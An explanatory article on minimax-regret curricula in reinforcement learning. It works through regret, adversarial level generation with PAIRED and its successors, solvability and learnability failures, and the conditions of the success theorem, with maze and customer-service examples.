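# Minimax-Regret Curricula in Reinforcement Learning: What They Guarantee and Where They Fail

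## Generated training tasks and the measure called regret

A minimax-regret curriculum is a reinforcement learning method for choosing the tasks on which an agent trains. A separate component, the adversary, picks the tasks on which the agent falls furthest short of the reward the best possible agent could have earned. That shortfall is the agent's regret. The method's central rule, to keep the largest regret as small as possible, comes from the decision theory of the 1940s and 1950s. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) applied the rule to the generation of training tasks in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. They used the name unsupervised environment design (UED) for the wider problem of automatically choosing a training distribution that adapts to the agent's current abilities.

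In reinforcement learning a program learns by trial and error. At each step it receives an observation, such as the part of a maze that lies in front of it, and takes an action. The environment then changes and returns a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns everything it has observed so far into its next action, possibly with some randomness. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise its return, the discounted sum of rewards that it earns in expectation:

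U(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here π is the policy, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives after ten steps adds about 0.35 to the return.

### Why developers generate tasks automatically

An agent learns from the situations in its training, so someone has to choose them. Dennis and colleagues give the example of a robot that learns in simulation to pick objects out of a warehouse bin. The objects can be arranged in many ways, including in stacks, and the developer may not know which arrangements are typical. Listing every awkward case could be impossible, and even a developer who knew them all would need a lot of time to specify a sensible distribution over them.

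Developers who train language models to use software have the same difficulty. Training may require thousands of interactions with each service, and many real services offer no public interface for that. Environments built by hand are scarce. *Agent World Model* (2026) counts three in τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents, and five in another collection, and it presents a pipeline that writes 1,000 environments as code backed by databases. In *MintAct* (2026), a coding agent writes simulated phone and desktop environments and tasks for them, then revises until the tasks are solvable. This produced about 16,300 tasks in 3,348 environments.

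The users an agent serves can also be simulated. In *EnvFactory* (2026), a language model plays the user. It receives a scenario, the dialogue so far and the current state of a database, but not internal identifiers that a real customer would not know. Simulated users can be difficult to deal with. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) orders existing ones from cooperative to vague, emotional and persona-driven.

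A large supply of tasks still leaves open which of them the agent should meet, and when. That is the question UED addresses.

### The underspecified environment and its levels

The usual model of a single task is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It consists of sets of states, actions and observations, a rule for how actions change the state, a rule for what the agent observes in each state, a reward function and a discount factor. Dennis and colleagues add a set Θ of free parameters in the rule for how the state changes, and call the result an underspecified POMDP, or UPOMDP. The developer supplies the simulator and leaves the parameters open. Each setting θ turns the simulator into one fully specified task, which researchers call a level.

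In a maze simulator, θ sets the walls and the goal, while the movement rules and the reward function stay the same across levels. In a customer-service simulator, θ could set the customer's problem, the contents of the database and how vaguely the customer writes. The original definition also lets θ change between time steps, which suits disturbances such as extra forces on a robot's joints, but most of the later theory keeps θ fixed within a level. The agent that trains on the levels is the student. Dennis and colleagues call it the protagonist, and other papers call the adversary the teacher.

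"Partially observable" means that the student does not see the full state, so it may not know which level it is in. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a pair of T-shaped mazes. The student walks up a corridor and must turn left or right at the end. The goal is on the left in one maze and on the right in the other, but the student's observations up to the turn are identical. Reaching the goal earns 1 and the wrong turn earns −1. Always turning left therefore earns 1 in one maze and −1 in the other, and no amount of training will let the student tell where the goal is before it turns.

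### Regret

The regret of a policy π on a level θ is the difference between two returns on that level:

Regret_θ(π) = U_θ(π*_θ) − U_θ(π)

U_θ(π) is the student's return on θ, and π*_θ is a policy with the highest possible return on θ. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) still uses this definition of regret.

The subscript in π*_θ means that the comparison is with the best policy for that single level, and a different level may have a different best policy. The comparison policy therefore behaves as if it knew the level in advance, so some regret can be impossible for any student to remove. In the maze with the goal on the left, the best policy is to turn left, which earns a return of 1, ignoring discounting. A student that tosses a fair coin at the junction earns 0 on average, so its regret is 1 in both mazes. With a simulated customer,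 the best policy for that customer fixes the right fault immediately and asks nothing. A student that first asks a sensible question loses a little return through the delay, so it has some regret even though asking was the right thing to do.

Some theoretical work avoids this complication by assuming that the policy can observe the level. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) does so in its main analysis and treats partial observability separately. If the student can see θ, one policy can be optimal on every level at once. The student's average regret over any mixture of levels then equals the gap between its average return and that of the best policy for that mixture. This equality fails in the T-mazes, where the student cannot see the goal. Over an even mixture of the two mazes, every policy that always makes a turn has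 an average regret of exactly 1, even though it does as well as any policy available to that student.

### Three ways to choose levels

Choosing levels without knowing what the student will face later resembles an older problem that philosophers and economists call decision under ignorance. A decision-maker knows the possible states of the world, the available actions and the outcome of every combination, but has no probabilities for the states. Here the levels are the states, policies are the actions and the return is the outcome. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, notes near-universal agreement that one should not choose an action if another does at least as well in every state and better in some. There is no clearly best way to choose among the remaining actions. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, examined various criteria by the axioms they satisfy, and Dennis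 and colleagues use his terminology to match the main ways of choosing levels to classical decision rules.

**Domain randomisation** draws levels from a fixed random distribution and ignores the student's progress. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes it as the special case in which the teacher values every level equally and so chooses among them at random. A student trained this way maximises its average return. With a uniform distribution, this matches Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which treats all states as equally likely when nothing makes one more likely than another.

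If all states are given equal probability, the choice between options can depend on how the states are divided. *Decisions under Ignorance* (2023) compares an option that pays 8 in one state and 2 in another with an option that pays 1 and 7. With equal probabilities the averages are 5 and 4, so the first option wins. If we split the second state into two duplicates and weight all three states equally, the averages become 4 and 5, and the preference reverses even though the options are the same. Level generators have the same problem. A program that scatters walls over random squares and a program that first draws a number of rooms can each sample its own parameters uniformly and still produce very different mazes.

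Averaging also lets a student neglect rare levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give the example of a mouse searching a maze for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner. A policy that runs to that corner and ignores the cheese earns close to the best average return if the other layouts are rare enough.

**A return-minimising adversary** picks the levels on which the student earns least. Machine-learning papers usually call it the minimax adversary, which is easy to confuse with minimax regret. It corresponds to Abraham Wald's maximin rule in statistical decision theory, which selects the action whose worst outcome is best. Leonard Savage objected that a decision-maker who follows Wald's rule might choose to ignore even extensive information, and he suggested working with regret instead. According to *Minimax and the value of information* (Sadler, 2015), Parmigiani suggested in 1992 that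 minimax regret has the same flaw.

**A regret-maximising adversary** picks the levels with the largest regret. The matching rule is minimax regret, which selects the action whose largest regret is smallest:

min over π of max over θ of Regret_θ(π)

Dennis and colleagues credit the minimax-regret rule to Savage, while Sinn (1980) credits both Savage and Niehans, who published in 1948. Manski interprets an action's maximum regret as its greatest distance from optimality across all states. On this reading, a minimax-regret choice makes that greatest distance as small as possible.

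The three rules can disagree even on a small problem. Suppose a customer-service agent must adopt one of only three possible policies and may meet any of three customers, with the returns below. The best available return is 10 on the refund, 10 on the exchange and 4 on the lost account.

| Policy | Refund | Exchange | Lost account | Average return | Lowest return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
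| A | 10 | 10 | 0 | 6.7 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4 | 6 |
| C | 7 | 7 | 3 | 5.7 | 3 | 3 |

Insufficient reason selects A, maximin selects B and minimax regret selects C. If the student currently plays C, a return-minimising adversary sends it the lost account, where it earns only 3. A regret-maximising adversary instead sends it a refund or an exchange, where it earns 7 out of a possible 10, because its regret there is 3, compared with 1 on the lost account.

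Dennis and colleagues also prove that, in finite UPOMDPs, a ranking of deterministic policies is equivalent to ranking them by expected return under some rule that assigns each policy its own distribution of levels if and only if the ranking meets two weak conditions. It must never prefer one policy to another if the first policy's best outcome is worse than the second's worst, and it must rank policies equally if they are certain to give the same outcome. Nearly every seriously proposed decision rule meets both conditions.

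### The student and the adversary as players in a game

When the adversary maximises the student's regret and the student minimises it, they are playing a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In practice, the student can maximise its return as usual. The best possible return on a level does not depend on what the student does, so for any given choice of levels, raising the return lowers the regret by the same amount.

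In the T-maze example, the adversary chooses where to put the goal and the student chooses which way to turn. Each entry in the payoff table is the student's regret for that pair of choices.

| | Goal on the left | Goal on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Student turns left | 0 | 2 |
| Student turns right | 2 | 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the student always turns left, the adversary does best to put the goal on the right. The student then does better to turn right, so the adversary moves the goal back to the left, and the cycle repeats forever.

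Randomising stops the cycle. Suppose the student turns left with probability p. Its expected regret is 2(1 − p) when the goal is on the left and 2p when it is on the right. The larger of the two is smallest at p = ½, where both equal 1, so the adversary gains nothing by favouring either side. If the adversary also puts the goal on each side half the time, the student's expected regret is 1 whichever way it turns. Neither player can then do better by changing its own strategy alone, which makes this pair of strategies a Nash equilibrium. Beukman and colleagues analyse a bet with the same structure, in which an agent stakes $100 on which of two levels it is in, and compare it to the children's game of matching pennies.

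The adversary's half-and-half strategy in this example is a distribution over levels, which is what a curriculum has to supply. Every finite game has at least one Nash equilibrium if the players may randomise. When the game is also zero-sum, the student's equilibrium strategy is a minimax-regret policy, meaning that it makes the student's largest expected regret as small as possible. The existence of such an equilibrium does not guarantee that a learning algorithm will find it.

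## Why maximising regret steers an adversary away from unsolvable tasks

An adversary that can design levels freely can always make the student fail by making the level unsolvable. In a maze, it only has to wall in the goal. Whether this benefits the adversary depends on its reward.

Suppose a maze pays nothing unless the student reaches the goal, and pays more the sooner the student gets there. The adversary can choose among three levels:

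| Level | Best possible return | Student's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed maze (no path to the goal) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open room | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Winding maze | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

A return-minimising adversary picks the sealed maze, where the student's return is lowest. Training cannot raise the student's return there, so the sealed maze always remains an optimal choice for the adversary, and the student receives no reward from which to learn. A regret-maximising adversary picks the winding maze, where the student earns 0.60 less than it could have. Sealing the goal would reduce both the student's return and the best possible return to 0, so the regret would also be 0.

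More generally, if no return can fall below 0, the regret on a level cannot exceed the best return available on it. To get a regret of 0.60, the adversary has to build a level on which some policy earns at least 0.60. The open room has low regret because the student already does nearly as well there as any policy could. Beukman and colleagues credit regret with avoiding both impossible levels and levels that are too easy.

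The same reasoning applies to simulated customers. Suppose an agent needs an order number to issue a refund, and the adversary decides how the customer behaves. One customer never gives the number, whatever the agent asks. The best possible return with this customer is 0, so a return-minimising adversary keeps sending them, but a regret-maximising adversary gains nothing by doing so. A second customer gives the number in the first message, and the student already handles this almost perfectly. A third has placed two orders and gives the right number only if the agent asks which item arrived broken. A skilled agent would earn 0.80 with this customer, but the student forgets to ask, often refunds the wrong item and earns 0.20. This gap is the largest of the three, so the regret-maximising adversary sends the third customer.

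This argument assumes that every policy does equally badly on an unsolvable level, but that depends on the reward function. If it deducts 0.02 for each message the agent sends, the best policy for the customer who never gives the number is to close the case immediately and earn 0. A student that asks twenty times earns −0.40, so its regret is 0.40 even though no refund was possible. The adversary would still prefer the third customer, but it would now choose the impossible one over the second. Training on the impossible customer might be useful, since the student could learn when to stop asking. A developer who relies on regret to exclude impossible tasks should check whether the reward function scores some ways of failing higher than others.

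### How a reward for speed produces a curriculum

Many levels may be solvable and still beyond the student. Which of them has the largest regret depends on whether the reward function favours fast solutions. In the maze experiments of Dennis and colleagues, reaching the goal pays

1 − 0.9 × (M/T)

where M is the step on which the agent arrives and T is the maximum length of an episode. An agent that never arrives earns 0.

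Suppose two mazes have best returns of 0.9 and 0.6. With a limit of 250 steps and no discounting, an optimal agent would finish them in about 28 and 111 steps. If the student fails on both, its return is 0 on each, so the two mazes are equally good choices for a return-minimising adversary. The regrets are 0.9 and 0.6, so a regret-maximising adversary chooses the shorter maze. *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (Gur, Jaques et al., 2021) states the general rule that, if the reward function favours efficiency, regret is highest on easy tasks that an optimal policy would finish in a few steps but the current policy still fails.

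The level that maximises regret changes as the student learns. Once the student's return on the shorter maze passes 0.3, its regret there drops below 0.6, and the longer maze becomes the better choice for the adversary. When the student can solve that one too, the adversary has to find a harder level. The curriculum therefore moves from easy to difficult levels, even though the adversary has no explicit measure of difficulty. Dennis and colleagues compare this to the "zone of proximal development", a term from educational psychology for tasks just beyond what a learner can manage alone.

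### Evidence from mazes and a hopping robot

The adversary has no access to the best possible return on a maze it has just built, so Dennis and colleagues trained a second agent, the antagonist, on the same levels as the student and used its return instead. In their algorithm, PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), the adversary's reward is the antagonist's return minus the student's. If the maze is sealed, both agents fail and the adversary's reward is zero.

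The mazes were grids of 13 by 13 free tiles inside a border wall. The adversary placed the student, then the goal, then up to 50 wall blocks. The student saw only a 5 by 5 area. The researchers compared PAIRED with domain randomisation and with a return-minimising adversary of the same design but without an antagonist. They also tested return minimisation with the adversary and student drawn from small populations.

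Experiments in generated mazes produced the result the incentive argument predicts. Under PAIRED, the shortest path to the goal started short and grew longer over training. The student solved mazes with increasingly long shortest paths, averaging about 15 steps. Students trained by either version of return minimisation solved mazes with paths about as long as those solved by students trained with domain randomisation.

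The researchers then tested the trained students on mazes they had not seen in training, with 10 trials for each of five random seeds. All three methods did well in the simplest test levels, although return minimisation was clearly worse in one with 50 scattered blocks. The differences were larger in the two hardest layouts that people had designed:

| Test level | PAIRED | Return minimisation | Domain randomisation |
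|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| Maze | 18% | 0% | 0% |

Each success rate comes from 50 trials across only five training runs, so PAIRED's 18% on the Maze level is just nine successes. The researchers also chose the training settings using validation levels that included a different maze and a different labyrinth. The test layouts were still new to the students, but similar layouts had influenced the settings. The results support the ranking of the methods better than the exact percentages.

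A second experiment used the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that learns to hop. The adversary applied extra torque to the robot's joints at every time step. The robot first trained for 100 iterations without interference. Over the next 300 iterations, the adversary's strength rose from a tenth of the robot's own to the full amount, and training then continued with no further limits. At full strength the return-minimising adversary could make hopping impossible, and the robot's return fell to zero and stayed there for the rest of training. PAIRED's adversary was equally strong but kept the task feasible, because torques that defeat both the student and the antagonist give it no reward. When the robot's mass and friction were later changed, the policy trained with PAIRED held up better.

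The hopper also shows that return minimisation can work if developers limit what the adversary can do. To set that limit, they must know in advance how much interference the student can withstand. PAIRED replaces the hand-set limit with a comparison between the student and the antagonist.

### An adversary may still build unsolvable levels

An unsolvable level has zero regret, so the adversary earns no reward for building one, but it still can. If the student performs optimally on every level, all levels have zero regret and the adversary has no reason to prefer solvable ones, so even an equilibrium can include unsolvable levels. An adversary that is still learning may also build them by accident.

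Accidents of this kind can stall training at the outset. Dennis and colleagues tried a second way of generating mazes, in which the adversary went through all 169 tiles in order and placed the student, the goal, a wall or nothing on each, instead of choosing a location for each object. This gave it more freedom, since it could use as many walls as there were tiles. Yet the students it trained solved paths of only about 2 steps on average, compared with about 15 under the first scheme.

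The researchers attribute this to an untrained adversary being more likely to produce impossible mazes under the second scheme. Neither agent can learn anything in these mazes, so both receive no reward and the estimated regret is zero. This gives the adversary no information about which change would make a maze solvable. The researchers recommend designing the adversary's actions so that even random choices can produce feasible levels. The incentive argument therefore assumes that the adversary generates solvable levels often enough to learn that they produce higher regret.

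### Solvable levels that teach the student nothing

A level is solvable if some policy does well on it, and learnable if training on it would improve the current student. High regret is good evidence that a level is solvable, but the level may still be far too hard for the student to learn from.

Gur, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Environment Generation for Zero-Shot Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, show how this can happen with a simple chain of states. The agent starts at one end, moves one state left or right at each step and receives a reward for success only at the other end. Every chain is solvable and, in their analysis, the best return is the same for all of them. Suppose success pays 1 and failure 0, the agent has just enough steps to reach the end, and an untrained agent moves in the right direction half the time. On a chain of N steps it succeeds with probability 0.5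 to the power N, and its regret is

1 − 0.5^N

Regret is 0.75 for two steps and 0.999 for ten, and it keeps rising with every step. The adversary therefore makes the chain as long as the simulator allows. With 20 steps, the agent would succeed about once in a million episodes, which is too rarely to learn from. Here, maximising regret and minimising return select the same level. Gur and colleagues conclude that such an adversary could slow learning even more than domain randomisation.

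The example depends on having no reward for speed, and the analysis also ignores discounting. If rewards lose 1% of their value per step, the regret on a chain of N steps becomes 0.99^N × (1 − 0.5^N). Regret then peaks at six steps, where the untrained agent succeeds once in 64 attempts, and falls to 0.82 by 20 steps. Even a mild discount can therefore restore the adversary's preference for easier levels in this example, provided the adversary can measure regret accurately.

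PAIRED cannot measure regret that accurately, because its estimate is only as good as the antagonist. If neither the antagonist nor the student ever reaches the end of a long chain, the estimated regret is 0, although the true regret is close to its maximum. The estimate then doesn't reward the adversary for building the long chain, but it also doesn't signal that a shorter one would be better. In their 2021 paper on web navigation, Gur and colleagues describe a shopping site whose home page has many clickable elements, only one of which leads to the account page. Almost everything the agents try earns a small penalty, so their returns are nearly equal and the estimated regret is very small, even though the reward function includes a penalty for each step.

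The 2022 experiments produced this failure. In grid levels where the agent had to combine subtasks such as fetching a key and opening a box, often no agent earned any reward, and training with PAIRED stalled. Agents trained with PAIRED solved 16% of these tasks, and their success rates ranged from 6% to 20% on five test websites for logging in, entering an address, paying, booking a flight and shopping.

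Gur and colleagues responded with CoDE (Compositional Design of Environments), an algorithm that adds a difficulty budget to the adversary's reward. In its basic form, the budget depends on N, the number of parts in a level, such as form fields or buttons, and N_max, the maximum allowed. The adversary gains N/N_max if the best agent in a small population succeeds and loses the same amount if that agent fails. For a page with 8 parts out of a possible 20, this is a gain or loss of 0.4. When all the agents are failing, the adversary can therefore reduce its loss by building smaller levels, an incentive that regret alone did not provide. CoDE also compares the best agent with the population's average instead of using a fixed antagonist. It solved 45% of the grid tasks and between 92% and 98% of the tasks on the five test websites.

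Unlike regret alone, the budget requires someone to choose a countable measure of a level's difficulty. The number of fields works for web forms, but the number of requests may not work for customer service, where one misleading request can be harder to handle than five plain ones. Gur and colleagues report that the budget is unsuitable for tasks without a goal state. It was also sensitive to tuning. In one comparison, raising the return threshold for success from −0.2 to 0.2 cut the success rate on the flight-booking site from 87% to 10%. Because the adversary no longer maximises regret alone, guarantees derived from the regret game do not automatically carry over.

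Even when regret is measured accurately, a student may have nothing to learn from a solvable task. Both of Beukman and colleagues' T-shaped mazes are solvable, for example, but a student that already turns left half the time has nothing more to learn from them.

### Generating instructions and layouts together

It is harder to ensure that tasks are solvable when a program generates the instruction as well as the surroundings. For example, an agent can't follow an instruction to open a red door in a grid without doors. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem with ATLAS, a method that pairs a grid layout with an instruction of up to five stages, such as going to a ball and then to a red square. Each pair counts as one level here.

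Sampling instructions and layouts independently made only 2.7% of the pairs solvable, or about 110 in a batch of 4,096. Restricting instructions to objects that appeared in the layout raised this to 83.4%. The rest were still unsolvable for reasons such as a key the agent could not reach. Guaranteeing solvability may require solving each problem while generating it.

During training ATLAS therefore relies on regret to filter the pairs. It was tested with two existing methods of selecting levels.

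In robust level replay (PLR⊥), the program samples pairs at random, stores those with high estimated regret and trains the student only on stored pairs. ACCEL also edits stored pairs to create new ones. Both methods use the student's highest return on a pair so far as an estimate of the best possible return. If the student has never solved a pair, its highest return there is 0, so the pair's estimated regret cannot exceed 0 as long as the student predicts a non-negative return. Other estimators can assign high regret to unsolvable pairs.

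Under independent sampling, the share of stored pairs that were solvable rose to nearly 100% during training. Students trained by domain randomisation, which continued to use mostly impossible pairs, solved almost none of the sampled test problems. However, this filter cannot distinguish a solvable pair that the student has never solved from an impossible one.

The researchers wrote a program that checks solvability. It works out which objects the agent can reach and tries different orders of unlocking doors, since opening a door can make a later instruction about a locked door impossible. They used it to measure the sampled batches and to assemble test problems, while the training methods used only the regret scores. Such a check is practical in a grid with a few simple rules. For a simulated customer played by a language model, a developer could check that the order number appears in the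 customer's scenario, but could less easily check that the customer would ever reveal it.

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues also tested how much of the benefit came from filtering out impossible pairs. When they trained on the batches that were 83.4% solvable, domain randomisation caught up with both regret-based methods and solved about 91.6% of the hand-designed test problems. The regret-based methods improved by only about 1 to 3%. With more complex instructions that could branch, domain randomisation did slightly better than level replay on these batches. In this benchmark, most of the advantage of selecting levels by regret came from avoiding unsolvable ones.

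## What a minimax-regret policy guarantees

If training ends with a minimax-regret policy, the developer gets one guarantee that needs no further assumptions. On every level, the policy's regret is at most r*, the smallest worst-case regret that any policy can achieve:

Regret_θ(π_MMR) ≤ r* = min over π of max over θ′ of Regret_θ′(π)

This follows from the definition. The policy's largest regret over all levels is r*, so its regret on any one level cannot be larger. Beukman and colleagues note that the inequality holds trivially. It applies even to levels the student never met in training, provided they belong to the level space Θ, and to any mixture of levels, because the average of numbers that are at most r* is also at most r*. A developer can therefore rely on the bound without knowing how often each kind of level will come up later.

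The value of the guarantee depends on the size of r*. Suppose success pays 1, failure pays 0 and there is no discounting, so that the return on a level is simply the probability of success. If some policy always succeeds on a level, the best return there is 1, and the bound becomes

probability of success ≥ 1 − r*

With r* = 0.05, the student succeeds at least 95% of the time on every solvable level, but with r* = 0.5, the bound guarantees only a 50% success rate.

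r* can easily be large. Suppose a customer-service agent must send each case to one of four departments after reading a single message, and four customers who each need a different department write the same message. The agent's probabilities of choosing the four departments add up to 1, so at least one customer reaches the right department no more than a quarter of the time. The agent does best for the worst-served customer by choosing each department with probability 0.25, so r* = 0.75. Yet all four cases are solvable, since each has a policy that always sends it to the right department.

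When faster solutions get more reward, the bound is weaker on levels that take longer to solve. If the best return on a level is b, the student's return is at least b − r*. With r* = 0.3, the student must average at least 0.5 in a maze whose best return is 0.8. No success in that maze gives more than 0.8, so the student must reach the goal at least 62.5% of the time. In a longer maze whose best return is 0.25, the student could fail every time and its regret would still be below 0.3.

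### When one policy can be optimal everywhere

If a single policy is optimal on every level, its regret is zero everywhere, so r* = 0 and every minimax-regret policy is also optimal on every level. Such a policy exists when the student can observe the whole level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues construct it by choosing an optimal policy for each level and following that policy whenever the level appears. In their cheese mazes, the mouse observes all the walls and the position of the cheese, so one policy can take the shortest path in every layout.

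*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) uses similar reasoning for MAESTRO, a method that builds curricula for two-player games. In a fully observable zero-sum game, a MAESTRO student at equilibrium plays a Nash equilibrium strategy on every level in the training distribution, because it can adapt its play to each level. For a single student facing a regret-maximising adversary, the conclusion also covers levels outside the distribution. At equilibrium, no level has higher regret than the adversary's levels, so if regret is zero on those, it is zero on every level.

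Training usually stops short of the exact optimum. If a policy's largest regret is within ε of r*, its regret on any level is at most r* + ε. When the student can observe the level, r* is 0, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues conclude that the policy's return is within ε of the best possible on every distribution of levels. They also prove the converse, that a policy whose return is within ε of the best possible on every distribution has a largest regret of at most ε.

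Coming within ε of the best average return on one fixed distribution is a much weaker guarantee. If returns range from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.01, the mouse that always runs to the corner can meet this standard when the cheese is elsewhere in only 1% of the training mazes. If the cheese is later elsewhere in 90% of mazes, that mouse can lose almost 0.9 of the available return. A mouse whose largest regret in any maze is 0.01 loses at most 0.01 under the same change.

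When the student cannot observe the level, the bound has an extra term. On a new distribution of levels, the student's return may fall short of the best available by as much as ε plus the difference between r* and the lowest average regret that any policy could achieve on that distribution. In the example with four departments, suppose that every customer after deployment states their problem clearly. An agent could serve these customers with zero regret, so the extra term equals r*, which is 0.75. A minimax-regret policy may therefore send three-quarters of them to the wrong department. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that a large extra term undermines the robustness guarantee.

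### The success theorem

Developers often care less about the exact return than about whether the agent completes the task. Dennis and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a minimax-regret policy succeeds on every level where success is possible, even if r* is above zero. The conditions are:

- **Two bands.** Every achievable return is either a success, between S_min and S_max, or a failure, between F_min and F_max. Every success pays more than every failure.
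- **Narrow bands.** The width of each band is smaller than the gap between them, S_min − F_max.
- **A single successful policy.** One policy succeeds on every level on which any policy can succeed.

The proof compares the minimax-regret policy with this single successful policy. Call the successful policy σ and the gap C.

1. On a solvable level, the best return is at most S_max and σ earns at least S_min. Its regret is therefore at most S_max − S_min, which is less than C.
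2. On an unsolvable level, every policy's return lies in the failure band. The regret of σ is therefore at most F_max − F_min, which is also less than C.
3. The largest regret of σ is thus less than C. Since r* is the smallest largest regret that any policy can achieve, r* is less than C as well.
4. Suppose that a policy fails on a solvable level. The best return there is at least S_min and the policy earns at most F_max, so its regret is at least C.
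5. A minimax-regret policy has no regret above r*, which is less than C. It therefore cannot fail on a solvable level.

The single policy must succeed everywhere but need not be optimal on any level, so the theorem can be useful in some cases where the student cannot observe the level. Suppose a successful refund gives a reward of 1, asking the customer a question reduces the reward by 0.05, and an unsuccessful case gives between −0.05 and 0. An agent that always asks one question before acting earns 0.95 with every customer, while an agent that already knew the problem would earn 1. The agent that asks therefore has a regret of 0.05 on every level, far less than the gap of 0.95 between success and failure. Every minimax-regret policy must therefore resolve every case that can be resolved.

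### Two cases where other decision rules fail

Dennis and colleagues use two payoff tables to show that neither maximin nor averaging has this property. In both, successes score 75 to 100 and failures score −1 to 0. These ranges are 25 and 1 wide, which is narrow enough given the gap of 75 between them.

The first table has a solvable level and an unsolvable one.

| Policy | Level 1 | Level 2 | Lowest return | Largest regret |
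|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| B | 100 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Maximin selects A, because A's lowest return is 0 and B's is −1. This gives up a return of 100 on level 1 to avoid losing 1 on level 2, where no policy could succeed. Minimax regret selects B. The best possible return on level 2 is 0, so B's regret there is only 1, while A's regret on level 1 is 100.

The second table has five levels, all solvable.

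| Policy | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Average return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 25 |
| B | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| D | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| E | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| F | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 80 | 100 |

If the levels are weighted equally, policies B to F each have an average return of 80, and A has 75. Maximizing the average return therefore selects a policy that fails on one level in five, although A succeeds on every level. Minimax regret selects A from these six policies.

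No fixed training distribution over these levels would give A the highest average return. The five levels' weights add up to 1, so at least one level has a weight of 0.2 or less. The policy that fails only on that level has an average return of at least 80, which is higher than A's 75.

### What goes wrong without each condition

The requirement that successes have similar returns rules out cases like this one. Suppose there are only two policies and any return of 10 or more counts as a success.

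| Policy | Level 1 | Level 2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| Specialist | 100 | 0 | 10 |

The steady policy succeeds on both levels, but on level 1 it earns 90 less than the best possible return. The specialist fails on level 2 but loses only 10 by doing so, and minimax regret therefore selects it. A mediocre success can cause more regret than a failure here because the success band is 90 wide, while the gap between success and failure is only 10.

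A similar problem arises when failures can have widely different returns. Suppose a customer-service agent gets a reward of 10 for a refund and a penalty for every message, so that a long and fruitless conversation can end at −100. One customer gives the order number after a few requests and another never gives it. A persistent agent gets 10 with the first customer and −100 with the second. An agent that closes every case immediately gets 0 with both. The persistent agent's largest regret is 100 and the other agent's is 10. If these are the only two policies, minimax regret selects the agent that closes every case, even though it never issues a refund.

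The requirement that one policy succeed in every case matters even when both bands are narrow. Suppose 100 customers send the same message saying their order is wrong, and the agent must issue either a refund or a replacement without asking anything. A replacement is right for 99 of them and earns a reward of 9, while a refund is right for the other one and earns 10. The wrong choice always earns 0. The success band is 1 wide and the gap between success and failure is 9, but no policy succeeds with all 100 customers.

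An agent that always sends a replacement has a regret of 10 on the one customer it fails. An agent that always issues a refund has a regret of 9 on each of the other 99. The minimax-regret choice between these two policies is to always issue a refund, because its maximum regret is lower, even though it fails 99 customers out of 100. If the agent may randomise, the minimax-regret policy issues a refund about 53% of the time, so it still fails each of the 99 customers more often than not.

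Partial observability creates this situation whenever two levels look the same to the student until they require different actions, as in the pair of T-shaped mazes. The condition can still hold if the student can gather the missing information in time and without losing much reward, as the agent that asks one question does.

### Which reward functions have narrow enough bands

The width of the success band depends on how strongly the reward favours speed. In the mazes that Dennis and colleagues used, a student that reaches the goal in M of the T permitted steps receives 1 − 0.9 × (M/T), and one that fails receives 0. Successful students therefore receive between 0.1 and nearly 1. The success band is almost 0.9 wide, but the gap between failure and the slowest success is only 0.1, so the success theorem does not apply to this reward function. PAIRED's results suggest that the method can work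 in these mazes, but the theorem doesn't explain them.

A weaker speed bonus solves the problem. If the factor is 0.4 instead of 0.9, the reward for success is 1 − 0.4 × (M/T), which ranges from 0.6 to 1, so the band is 0.4 wide and the gap is 0.6. Any factor below 0.5 keeps the gap wider than the band. However, a weaker bonus also reduces the adversary's incentive to start with easy mazes, because short and long mazes then differ less in regret.

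Discounting can also widen the band. Suppose failure gives a reward of 0 and success gives a reward of 1, which loses 1% of its value for each step after the first. A success on step 70 is then worth slightly less than half as much as a success on step 1, so the bands are narrow enough only if episodes last at most 69 steps.

### Students that randomise

The theorem treats each policy's result on a level as either a success or a failure, but a student that randomises does not fit this description. In the five-level table, a student could toss a coin at the start to choose between B and C. Its expected return on level 1 would be 50, which lies in neither band.

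Allowing such students changes which policy is best. A student that chooses among B, C, D, E and F with equal probability has an expected return of 80 on every level, so its regret is 20 everywhere, compared with 25 for A. It therefore has a lower maximum regret than A, even though it fails one attempt in five and A never fails.

As in the T-mazes, the student must randomise at equilibrium, which rules out A. For any distribution of levels the adversary chooses, at least one of the other five policies earns a higher average return than A, so a return-maximising student would switch.

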